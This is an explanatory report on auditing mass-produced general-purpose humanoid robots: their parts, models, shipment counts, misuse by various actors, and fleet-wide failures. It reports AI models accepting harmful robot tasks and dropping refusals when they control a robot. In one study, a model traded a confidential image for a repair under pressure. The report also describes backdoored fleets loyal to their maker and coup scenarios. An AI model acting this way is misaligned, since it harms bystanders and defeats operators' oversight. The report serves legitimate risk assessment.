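# Risks of mass-produced general-purpose robots, and how to audit them after they are built

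## What a general-purpose robot is and what an audit of one must answer

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot with arms or hands whose tasks come from software that someone loads after it leaves the production line. The best-known kind is the humanoid, which has a roughly human shape and either walks on two legs or rolls on a wheeled base. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly all the large manufacturers are Chinese. Most of these robots perform at events, greet visitors or collect data for research, and a smaller number carry parts in factories and warehouses. The same body can do any of these jobs, and its manufacturer can change the software long after the sale. A regulator, insurer or large buyer who wants to know what a robot model might do has to examine it, sometimes without help from the company that designed it. A post-manufacture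 audit is an examination of finished robots by someone who did not oversee their design or production.

An inspector can determine much more easily what an ordinary factory robot can do. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines for jobs such as assembly, inspection and sorting. For example, an engineer can reprogram a welding arm bolted to the floor, or swap its torch for a gripper, but the mounting, the tool and the fence still limit what the arm can do, and a safety assessor can list its possible uses. Safety standards developed around such machines. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that the two main standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, cover robot arms and robots that share a workspace with people, and that a standard for humanoids was still under development when McKinsey wrote.

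Little of this applies to a machine like the X2, a small humanoid from the Shanghai firm AgiBot. Counterpoint Research (2026) lists versions of the X2 for entertainment, visitor guidance, teaching and research, and data collection. Someone who took an X2 apart could measure its reach and strength and find out what its cameras cover, but could not tell what job it does.

### The parts an auditor will meet

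An electric motor drives each joint through a gearbox. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and a small circuit board controls the motor's current. McKinsey advises makers to cut costs by packing these parts into sealed, repeatable units. This helps with price and repair but makes inspection awkward, because a humanoid with thirty such joints contains thirty small computers, each with its own software and behind its own cover.

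The body also sets limits that software updates cannot remove. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, and most robot hands have far fewer than the 20 to 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways of moving) of a human hand. Other limits look physical but are set in software. A maker can cap a joint's speed and force below what the motor could deliver, so an auditor has to measure the motor to find the true maximum rather than trust the data sheet.

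A typical humanoid carries cameras, microphones, balance sensors and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The data it uses to cross a room are usually enough to draw a plan of the room. It normally has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and some models add a cellular modem. The modem deserves early attention, because its traffic bypasses the network of the operator (the person or organisation that uses the robot day to day) and never appears in the operator's logs.

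The onboard computing is usually split between a fast controller, which keeps the robot upright and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second or more, and a larger computer with a graphics processor, which interprets the camera images and selects the robot's actions. Both rely on firmware, the stored software that runs the motors, sensors, radios and start-up. Firmware is small but important because it can determine which other software the robot will accept.

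Part of the robot system runs on the maker's cloud service, which may hold user accounts, let staff steer a robot remotely, and run models too large for the onboard computer. The service also receives telemetry (data the robot sends out about itself and its surroundings) and sends back over-the-air updates (new software delivered by radio or internet after the sale). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes Tesla's plans for such a loop, in which 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus humanoids would practise tasks and feed the results into the next version of their AI model. An auditor testing an Optimus in a lab would have only one version of the robot and no access to the servers.

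### From camera image to movement

The software that makes a robot general-purpose is increasingly a robot foundation model, a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model. Its developers start with a network already trained on images and text, which can, for instance, answer questions about a photograph. They then record camera images, instructions and robot movements while people steer robots by hand through many tasks, and train the network further on these recordings until it reproduces the movements.

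In use, the model works in a loop. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", into lists of numbers. The network processes both together and outputs a movement. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take a new picture, and the loop repeats, often several times a second.

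A language model outputs tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, so one common design represents movements as tokens too. The developers take 256 rarely used tokens and assign each one a small interval of motion. If the hand can move between −5 and +5 centimetres along one axis in a single step, each interval is 10/256 of a centimetre wide, or about 0.4 millimetres. With the intervals numbered from 0 to 255, token number k means a movement of −5 + (k + ½) × 10/256 centimetres, so token 192 moves the hand forward by about 2.5 centimetres. Seven tokens describe a full step of one arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The fast controller then computes the motor commands for that step. Other designs instead attach a second, smaller network that produces a short run of smooth movements at once. Counterpoint Research also describes newer models that predict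 both how the scene will change and what to do next.

A vision-language-action model contains no list of tasks, and this is the property that matters for an audit. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, often billions, and "put the cup on the tray" is not written anywhere among them. An auditor can read a conventional program line by line to see which jobs it covers, but has to run experiments to find out what a vision-language-action model can do.

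Many humanoids at work today do not depend on such a model, or use one for only some tasks. Some play back scripted routines, and others are steered remotely by a person. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) states that most current uses remain specialised and often need this kind of human teleoperation. An auditor who watches a robot fold a towel should first establish whether a script, a model or a remote operator is controlling it.

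### Robots shipped and robots planned

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of nearly three. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, has the lowest, at about 7,000. It counts only full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres, for commercial and professional use. It leaves out consumer and military robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia put the number at about 13,000, as TechNode (2026) reported. MERICS puts Chinese production at 12,800, or about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,200 worldwide. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a count of 16,000, and the research firm IDC reached about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). A Chinese industry alliance, in figures that CNMRA published,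 attributes about 20,000 to Chinese companies alone.

A round figure of 15,000 for 2025 is therefore a fair midpoint, though it matches none of these counts. The counts differ partly because of robot size. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots that IDC credits to AgiBot were full-size, so a height rule like the federation's would exclude most of AgiBot's output. Rivalry may explain some of the remaining difference. Omdia credited Unitree, the Hangzhou company in second place, with 4,200 robots, while Unitree claimed more than 5,500.

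The numbers for 2026 are larger and still unsettled. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, while WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100. For the third quarter, ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's total of more than 16,000, with 28.8% for AgiBot, 26.1% for Unitree and 19.8% for UBTech, a Chinese maker that had held only 4.4% in the first half. The table below estimates each maker's nine-month shipments by multiplying its third-quarter share by that total and adding its half-year figure. AgiBot's production claims imply that it built roughly 15,000 robots in nine months, close to the estimated 14,300 shipped. It passed 5,000 robots about three months before its 10,000th on 30 March 2026, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026),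 and had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

American makers are far behind. South China Morning Post's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026) puts Tesla and Figure AI, a Californian start-up, at roughly 150 robots each for that year. Tesla, Figure AI, Boston Dynamics (maker of the Atlas humanoid) and 1X (the Norwegian-founded maker of NEO) are all absent from Counterpoint's top five for 2026. The fifth-placed company shipped 650 robots in the first half of the year, so each of these four must have shipped fewer in that period.

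| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped January–September 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 14,300 | no unit target given |
| Unitree | 4,200 (Omdia) or over 5,500 (own figure) | about 11,200 | no unit target given |
| UBTech | 1,000 | about 4,100 | 5,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 |
| Tesla | about 150 | under 650 in the first half | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |
| Figure | about 150 | under 650 in the first half | no unit target given |
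| 1X | no separate count | under 650 in the first half | no unit target given |
| Boston Dynamics | no separate count | under 650 in the first half | capacity of 30,000 a year by 2028 |

The last column is much less reliable than the others. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2025 that the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he spoke of several hundred (International Business Times Australia, *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*, 2026). The target of 20,000 a week comes from ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla started a production line in October 2026 but does not plan to deliver to outside customers until the end of 2027. The Boston Dynamics figure is the capacity planned by its owner, Hyundai, which Korea JoongAng Daily reported alongside a July 2026 American ban on imports of new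 foreign humanoid models.

Forecasts for full-year 2026 shipments range from 50,000 (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America). With 38,000 shipped by September, reaching 50,000 would take only 12,000 more, fewer than were shipped in the third quarter alone. Bank of America's forecast looks out of reach, since it would require shipping 52,000 in three months.

### Three meanings of "undisclosed purpose"

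People who worry that a robot's purpose is undisclosed can mean different things, and each worry takes different evidence to settle.

Often nobody has decided what a general-purpose robot will be used for. A rental firm might buy fifty small humanoids, send them to a wedding on Saturday and a trade fair on Monday, and not know what they will do in March. This is normal in the trade, and the statistics reflect it. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research put entertainment, research and data collection at over 60% of shipments, while the firm behind the rival count put "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%. Both can be right if a dancing robot that is rented out counts as entertainment in one count and commercial use in the other. When no purpose has been fixed, the auditor can only work out the limits of what the robot could do.

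In other cases the maker or the buyer knows the purpose but the public does not. Suppose an interior ministry orders 2,000 humanoids for crowd control under a confidential contract. The machines may be identical to the ones in a theme park. An auditor would learn nothing about the ministry's plans by opening them up, but might learn something from contracts, training records and former employees.

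The remaining possibility is a hidden function, which is something the robot can do that someone built in and did not disclose to the buyer. For example, a reception robot might greet visitors for a year and then, on a set date, begin to take commands from a stranger. The stranger's access is a backdoor, and the date is its trigger, the condition that activates the hidden function. Hidden functions can also be mundane. According to security researchers, Unitree humanoids sent data to outside servers without notifying their owners. Technical examination can produce direct evidence of a hidden function, because the function has to exist somewhere in the chips, the firmware, the model or the cloud service.

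### What the audit has to answer

The rental firm example shows why an audit that tries to find "the purpose" of a general-purpose robot will usually fail. An audit can, at least partly, answer three narrower questions.

An audit should establish an upper bound on what the robot can do. If the hand has the strength and joints to work a door handle but this week's software cannot manage it, the auditor should record that the robot can open doors, because an update could add the skill overnight. The audit should give full credit for limits in the hardware, such as a weak hand or a two-hour battery, but not for limits in the software. One could fairly object that an upper bound exaggerates the danger of robots that, according to McKinsey, can manage simple grasps but lack the finer dexterity of everyday human tasks, but this objection holds only where the hardware is the limit.

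The operator is rarely the only one who can control the robot. The maker can change its behaviour through updates, and a remote worker may be able to take over its arms. Anyone who steals the right password or cryptographic key gains the powers that go with it. The auditor needs to list everyone who can give the robot orders, what each of them can make it do, and which order the robot follows when two conflict.

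An audit must answer whether the robot behaves the same when nobody is testing it. More testing alone cannot settle this. A laboratory that runs ten robots for three hours a day, about one battery charge, accumulates 900 hours in thirty days. On the same schedule, a fleet (all the robots that share a design and software) of 10,000 runs for 30,000 hours a day, so it passes 900 hours in about 43 minutes on average. Rare failures will therefore turn up in the fleet first. Testing is even less likely to find a deliberate trigger, because whoever chose it could pick a date, place or object that no laboratory is likely to try.

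### What is missing when the audit starts with finished machines

An auditor who arrives after production works without the robot's circuit diagrams, parts lists, source code, or records of the data used to train its model. Without these, it is hard to tell whether an unusual feature is harmless or a threat. An unlabelled chip near the radio may be a leftover from an earlier version, a cheap substitute, or an implant. Finding out which may take weeks of laboratory work, whereas an auditor with a parts list could do it in a minute.

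The auditor has also not seen the production line. Optimus contains roughly 10,000 unique parts, according to International Business Times Australia, and a supplier can change one of them between batches without anyone outside noticing. Somebody on the line also loads the first firmware and the cryptographic keys. An auditor who was not there cannot tell who had access, or whether the robot being tested was made the same way as those on sale. Buying units anonymously through ordinary dealers helps the auditor test robots like the ones customers get, whereas an invited inspector sees the machines that the maker chooses to show.

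The hardest thing to replace is a trusted reference unit, a robot or chip that the auditor knows to be unaltered. An auditor who has one mostly needs to look for differences between it and the others. Without one, the auditor can still compare the suspect robots with each other. This may expose tampering with one machine in twenty, but it won't reveal a hidden function that the maker built into every robot.

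## Listing what a fleet could be misused for

An auditor can list most of the possible harms before anyone opens a robot. The maker's data sheet, the price and a few hours with one unit are enough to learn how far the robot travels, what it can lift and who can give it orders. The auditor can then use the list to decide what to inspect most closely. For example, if a robot can barely carry a shopping bag but films every room it enters, the auditor should spend more time on its radio, which could transmit the footage, than on its motors.

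An auditor can start with scenarios, such as a robot attacking a visitor, and ask whether this model could carry them out. Scenarios are easy to explain to a minister or a board, but people think first of scenes from films and overlook less dramatic harms such as stalking or extortion. The auditor can instead pair each of the robot's capabilities with each kind of person who might control it. This is tedious, and many of the combinations turn out to be trivial, but it suits a machine that can do far more than its advertised jobs. The auditor can later use scenarios to illustrate the worst combinations.

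### Capabilities crossed with actors

Every list should include six capabilities. Mobility determines which rooms a robot can reach, and manipulation determines whether it can open a door or use a tool there. Strength and battery life limit how much force it can apply and for how long. Onboard computing determines whether the robot can act without a connection, and therefore whether cutting the network would stop it. Cameras and microphones should be listed separately. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that a mobile robot can collect data that fixed microphones and security cameras cannot.

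The actors differ mainly in how many robots they can reach. In the table, a criminal gets hold of individual robots, while a hijacker takes control of robots that stay with their owners.

| Actor | Robots within reach | Capabilities that matter most | Harms to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Units it owns or rents | Sensors, strength | Spying on staff or family, intimidation |
| Criminal | Units bought, rented or stolen | Mobility, manipulation | Theft, stalking, assault from a distance |
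| Hijacker | Every unit with the same security flaw | Onboard computing, mobility | Extortion, sabotage, many attacks at once |
| Maker | The whole fleet | Sensors, onboard computing | Covert data collection, disabling the fleet |
| State | Its own units, and those of makers it can compel | All of them | Mass surveillance, repression, sabotage abroad |

For each combination, the auditor should ask what the robot adds to what this actor could already do. Otherwise the list fills up with harms that any tool makes possible. A criminal who wants pictures of an office can hide a cheap camera there, so a humanoid adds little unless it already works in the building. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a harm because a person could cause it too. A human stalker has to be present, gets tired and risks arrest, and an accomplice may refuse to help. A robot can remove any of these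 obstacles.

### The robot as an insider

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, provide the best-known list of this kind. They sort threats by actor and by level of harm:

| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency | General warfare |
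| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

This table lists only outsiders. It has no row for the operator, the maker or a country's own government, so an auditor who copied it would miss the people with the easiest access. Vermeer and colleagues discuss makers separately, warning that if Chinese companies became the main suppliers to the United States, their robots could allow spying and sabotage at scale.

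Their most useful idea for an auditor is that a compromised robot is an insider threat. Security staff use the term for harm done by someone with legitimate access, such as a bookkeeper who steals from the accounts. A cleaning robot goes through locked doors every morning without seeming out of place, so an attacker who takes control of it doesn't need to break in. The list should therefore record where a fleet works as well as what it can do, because the same humanoid is a much bigger risk in a hospital pharmacy than in a car park.

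Vermeer and colleagues also warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The number needs care. Their count of robots pools autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots of other kinds, whereas manufacturers have shipped only about 53,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Their most detailed scenario, a coordinated attack on infrastructure, relies largely on vehicles and drones. An update cannot give a delivery drone hands, and the paper reserves its worst cases for robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its authors concede that experts disagree about when such AI will arrive. (They also count a rogue AI among the possible attackers.)

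The warning applies most strongly to a fleet of identical humanoids that all accept software from one server. The maker, or anyone who takes over the server, could change the software on every unit overnight. AgiBot and Unitree together ship more than half of the world's new humanoids, so a handful of update systems reach most new units.

### A worked case: one, a hundred and ten thousand robots

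Unitree's G1 is a small humanoid with a public specification. It stands about 1.3 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms, moves at up to 2 metres a second and runs for about two hours on a charge. The basic version can hold about 2 kilograms with each arm and has no working fingers. Buyers of the developer version can add three-fingered hands and a computer with a graphics processor.

A single G1 adds little force to what a malicious person already has. At its full speed of 2 metres per second, the 35-kilogram robot has 70 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145,000 joules, roughly 2,000 times as much. Most adults could outrun a G1 or push it over, though a frail person could be badly hurt if it fell on them. However, someone who controls a G1, and who may be in another country, can move a camera and microphone around a building where people are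 used to seeing the robot.

Buying a hundred robots would make little sense for a criminal. At the $16,000 launch price of Unitree's G1, they would cost $1.6 million and deliver a total of 200 hours of work per charge, and people can be hired for far less. Controlling each robot remotely would also take a hundred operators. A hijacker, however, pays nothing for the hardware. Someone who took over a rental company's hundred robots could demand a ransom or collect recordings from every event the company served, and neither scheme would require the robots to do anything skilful.

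In a fleet of ten thousand robots, timing matters more than strength. If each robot runs for three hours a day, an average of 1,250 are running at any moment when use is spread evenly around the clock, and 3,750 when all use falls within the same eight working hours. An attacker who picked the hour could reach three times as many running robots, and more if idle ones can be woken remotely. The robots would be too scattered to gather into a crowd, but hundreds of small incidents in the same hour would strain the emergency services. The fleet's 30,000 hours of recordings a day from inside homes and workplaces would also be very valuable to an intelligence service.

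The G1's battery rules out long journeys and long sieges. Even at full speed for two hours, the robot would cover only 14 kilometres. A short attack is still possible, and a helper could keep a unit going by swapping its battery, which comes out quickly. The payload limit rules out carrying heavy equipment or restraining a healthy adult. Dexterity is the least dependable limit because the fingerless version, which cannot use most tools, can be fitted with better hands. An auditor should therefore rate the G1 with the best hand that fits it.

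A robot can also become more skilled without new parts. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports tests in which general AI models controlled a two-armed robot through four tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points.

### Whether the AI model would refuse

A maker can't assume that the robot's AI will refuse harmful orders, because some models have no way to refuse. The vision-language-action models tested in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), for example, output only movements. A developer can put a separate filter in front of such a model, but the filters in these experiments caught mostly blunt requests. In up to 95% of harmful runs, the task was completed without being flagged.

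A language model that plans a robot's actions can refuse harmful tasks. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat with Llama 2. They told each chatbot that a model controlled a robot with arms, gave it 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and workplace sabotage, and asked it to mark each task as acceptable or unacceptable and rate how feasible it was. HuggingChat accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user.

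All four chatbots rejected the task when it was called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted it when it was described plainly as photographing a shower room at regular intervals. This difference matters for an audit because a malicious operator would describe the movements without naming the crime.

The same team tested two other models, a version of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for discrimination by measuring how likely each was to complete a sentence harmfully. In the role of a security guard, Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high-risk. A patrol robot that relied on such a model could harm people even if no one intended harm, so the list should also cover ordinary use.

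The tests involved no robots, although Lindahl (2025), in a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that "robots powered by popular AI models" had failed them. Each chatbot rated the tasks in a table just once for each version of the prompt. Azeem and colleagues also called a model unsafe after a single failure. That rule is defensible for deciding whether to let a model control a robot, but it doesn't distinguish Copilot, which accepted one task, from HuggingChat, which accepted ten.

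Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, did use a real robot, a small wheeled one without arms. They made the AI model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a laptop displaying a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, though the researchers add that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but told the person where to find the laptop. Sharrock and colleagues did not put the same request to the models in text, so their result cannot show whether a safeguard that works in text fails once the model has a robot's camera.

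Newer experiments make that comparison directly, though with physical dangers rather than confidential documents. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, five unsafe tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the method of control. In 864 trials on a physical two-armed robot, six models refused 18% of the time when they set the gripper's position, and three refused 41% of the time when they set the joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

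Models often mistook one object for another, which explains some of these failures. But refusals stayed low in the simulator even when the researchers told the models what the objects were, so misidentification cannot be the only cause. The experiment was small, with a single wording for each task.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reached a different result for some of the same models. Its eleven tasks pair a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene, such as clearing away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Across six models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The closed models showed no measurable rise. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1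 Sol, which Sun and colleagues also tested, stayed at or below 10%.

Differences between the set-ups might explain this. Alt gave the models ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", a command for speaking to the operator, and background notes like those a working robot would have. Neither paper shows which of these differences matters. Until someone does, an auditor should not assume that a refusal rate measured on one robot applies to another, even if both use the same model.

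The open-weight results matter more for the list of harms, because a criminal can choose which model to run. Qwen3.8-27B's parameters, about 27 billion of them, take up 13.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, which fits in the memory of some computers small enough for a robot. Language models in general also often fail to refuse harmful instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models, given 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, complied 54.4% of the time on average. Perlo and colleagues note that researchers have also used prompts to make robots follow instructions they had refused. The list of harms should therefore assume that the robot will obey harmful instructions.

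### When the people in charge are the threat

A fleet that obeys orders can be dangerous even when the person giving them is entitled to do so. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in April 2025 that robots could make a coup possible without soldiers' consent. Someone who seizes power by force normally needs thousands of people to guard buildings and arrest opponents, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Robots that obey whoever controls their software would remove that check. Perlo and colleagues also briefly mention a coup as a possible result of concentrated control over robots.

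The G1 gives a rough idea of how close this is. Its battery lasts two hours, so guarding a post around the clock would take at least two robots, assuming charging takes as long as running. A thousand posts would need at least 2,000 robots, which is a little over five weeks of AgiBot's average output in 2026. Manufacturers could therefore build enough robots, but a 35-kilogram machine that can hold 2 kilograms in each arm cannot keep a crowd out of a ministry the way soldiers can. The argument concerns stronger robots than those on sale today.

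A robot fleet still needs people to charge it, repair it and approve its software, and those people could refuse to help a plotter. But they might number only a few dozen technicians, compared with thousands of soldiers in an army, and a plotter could pick them for loyalty. An auditor should therefore count how many people would have to cooperate before the fleet could act against the public. A fleet that needs two signatures from one office is more dangerous than an equally strong one that needs the consent of every local commander.

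A fleet needs far less strength for surveillance than for a coup, and today's robots already have the necessary sensors. Perlo and colleagues warn that officials or company staff with access to a fleet's cameras could follow people's movements all day and use what they learned to suppress dissent.

A fleet secretly loyal to its maker would be hard to recognise. Suppose a police force buys 2,000 robots and believes that only its commanders can direct them, but a hidden function gives the maker's orders priority. The robots would pass every exercise, because the maker would have no reason to intervene in one. If the force had since cut its human staff, the maker could disable it in a crisis by ordering the robots to stand still, without having them attack anyone. The list should therefore include stopping the whole fleet at once, which requires no dexterity and very little computing.

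Despite their warnings, Vermeer and colleagues judge that robots will probably bring more benefit than risk in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risk "if properly applied". This is plausible for a hotel with three robots, because each one has little force. But the paper contains no figures for costs or benefits, and it is hard for a buyer to make sure the practices are properly applied without seeing how the maker protects its servers.

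A judgement about most settings also does not apply to a whole fleet, because one fault or order can affect every unit at once. Suppose that 10,000 robots each produce a net benefit of $5,000 a year, or $50 million in total, and that a hostile takeover of the whole fleet would cost $10 billion. If the chance of a takeover is one in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $10 million and the fleet is well worth having. At one in 100, the expected loss is $100 million, twice the benefit. The expected loss equals the benefit at one in 200, and nobody has the data to say whether the risk for a real fleet is higher or lower than that. The buyers also get most of the benefit, while much of the loss would fall on people who never chose to have the robots nearby.

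## Listing the ways control of a fleet could be lost

People can lose control of a fleet even if nobody attacks it. Loss of control means that no human can reliably direct, correct or stop the robots, whether for twenty minutes or permanently. An auditor should list four routes to it: a shared error that makes every robot fail at once, an update that changes the AI model's behaviour, a misaligned AI that directs the robots, and a gradual dependence that leaves people unable to do without the robots. The evidence for these routes is uneven. Robotaxis, which have no arms but already work in fleets of thousands, have failed in groups several times, but nobody has yet seen an AI take over a fleet of robots.

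### A shared error

Robots that run the same software share its flaws. A flaw can stay hidden for months, until a robot encounters the condition that exposes it, such as a wet floor or a lost connection. If many robots encounter that condition at about the same time, they fail together.

Suppose that each of 10,000 robots fails independently about once in 10,000 days. The fleet has about one failure a day, which a technician can deal with. Now suppose instead that a single shared fault, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day, stops every robot. The average is still one robot failure a day, but the fleet would typically run for about 27 years without a failure and then lose all 10,000 robots at once.

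| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Worst day in five years | about 6 robots | 17% chance of losing all 10,000 |
| Chance that a trial of 100 robots for 100 days reveals the problem | 63% | 1% |

The trial is poor at detecting the shared fault because whether the fault appears depends on the day, not on the number of robots. A hundred robots tested for a hundred days give 10,000 chances to see an independent failure but only 100 to see the shared one. Adding robots to the trial would not help, but testing them in more varied conditions might.

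A cluster of similar failures in different places is a sign of a shared error. If failures were independent and equally likely at any hour, three would fall within the same hour only about once in ten years. An operator who sees three in an hour should assume that the whole fleet has the fault until someone shows otherwise.

One example of a shared error has been partly misreported. The robotaxi company Waymo suspended service in six American cities in May 2026 because its cars had driven onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a research note from an investment firm, states instead that the suspension came after a fleet of empty cars converged on an Atlanta neighbourhood, but its footnote cites a newspaper story about the floods.

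In a separate, smaller event, empty Waymo cars gathered in Atlanta. In WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*, a resident estimated that 50 cars had come through between six and seven one morning. When someone put a children's safety sign in the road, eight cars got stuck trying to turn around. Waymo said it had already addressed the routing but did not explain the cause.

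The floods are a better example of a shared error. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars because their software might not stop for a flooded lane, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Thousands of cars had the fault, though only a few encountered a flood. In June, the company again recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had entered closed construction zones on freeways. The American road safety regulator said every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

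Robots can also fail together because they depend on the same server. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific but unofficial cause: the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, and a rule meant to minimise risk made them stop where they were. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when dozens do it on a fast road, and a humanoid robot with the same rule might stop in a fire exit.

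Only some of Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped, perhaps about a tenth. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the local fleet at more than 1,000, but the Los Angeles Times gives it as "hundreds", which would make the share larger. Real fleets therefore fall between the two columns of the table, but even a tenth of 10,000 robots is 1,000 failures at once.

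A shared pool of human helpers can fail in the same way. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for human confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

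Queues like this grow quickly. Suppose 10,000 robots each ask for help once every eight hours, or about 21 requests a minute, and staff can answer 40 a minute. The robots hardly have to wait. If a blackout makes each robot ask once an hour, about 167 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes nearly 1,300 robots are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than half an hour. An auditor should therefore ask how many requests the maker's staff can handle when the whole fleet needs help, because waiting times on an average day don't show this.

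### A change in the model after an update

Waymo responded to the blackout problem with a software update for the whole fleet. Updates are the normal way to fix a shared fault, but a faulty update can also introduce a new fault into every vehicle that receives it.

The maker collects recordings of tasks that the robots do badly and uses them to train the model further. This training adjusts numbers throughout the model, so it can also alter behaviour that the maker never meant to change. The maker then tests the new version on only some of the tasks that customers give the robots. If the average score goes up, the maker sends out the new version, and within days the whole fleet is running a model whose behaviour no outside auditor has examined.

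A new version of a robot can succeed more often than the old one and still be more dangerous. Suppose the old version fails at 20 tasks in every 1,000, always by stopping, while the new version fails at 10, nine times by stopping and once by continuing when a person is in the way. The success rate rises from 98% to 99%, but if 10,000 robots each do 100 tasks a day, robots running the new version will continue when a person is in the way 1,000 times a day.

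A fleet that learns from its own practice, as Tesla plans for Optimus, could also spread unsafe habits. If some robots found that shoving a box was quicker than lifting it, and the scoring rewarded only speed, the next version could spread the habit to robots that work near children.

Robotaxis show how hard it is to be sure that an update has worked. According to Newswav's *Waymo halts robotaxi service in two US cities after flooding incidents*, the week before a car got stuck in Atlanta, Waymo had sent about 3,800 cars an update to reduce the flooding problem, and the company said that further improvements were needed. The problem returned in November, when several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In these cases, updates failed to fix an old problem, which is less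 alarming than an update that creates a new one.

The sign of a harmful update is a change that starts on the date of the new version. Staff may press the stop button more often, or a robot may do a familiar job in an unfamiliar way. Operators can notice this only if they record the software version with every incident, because otherwise a sudden change across the fleet looks like unrelated incidents at separate sites.

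### A misaligned AI that directs the robots

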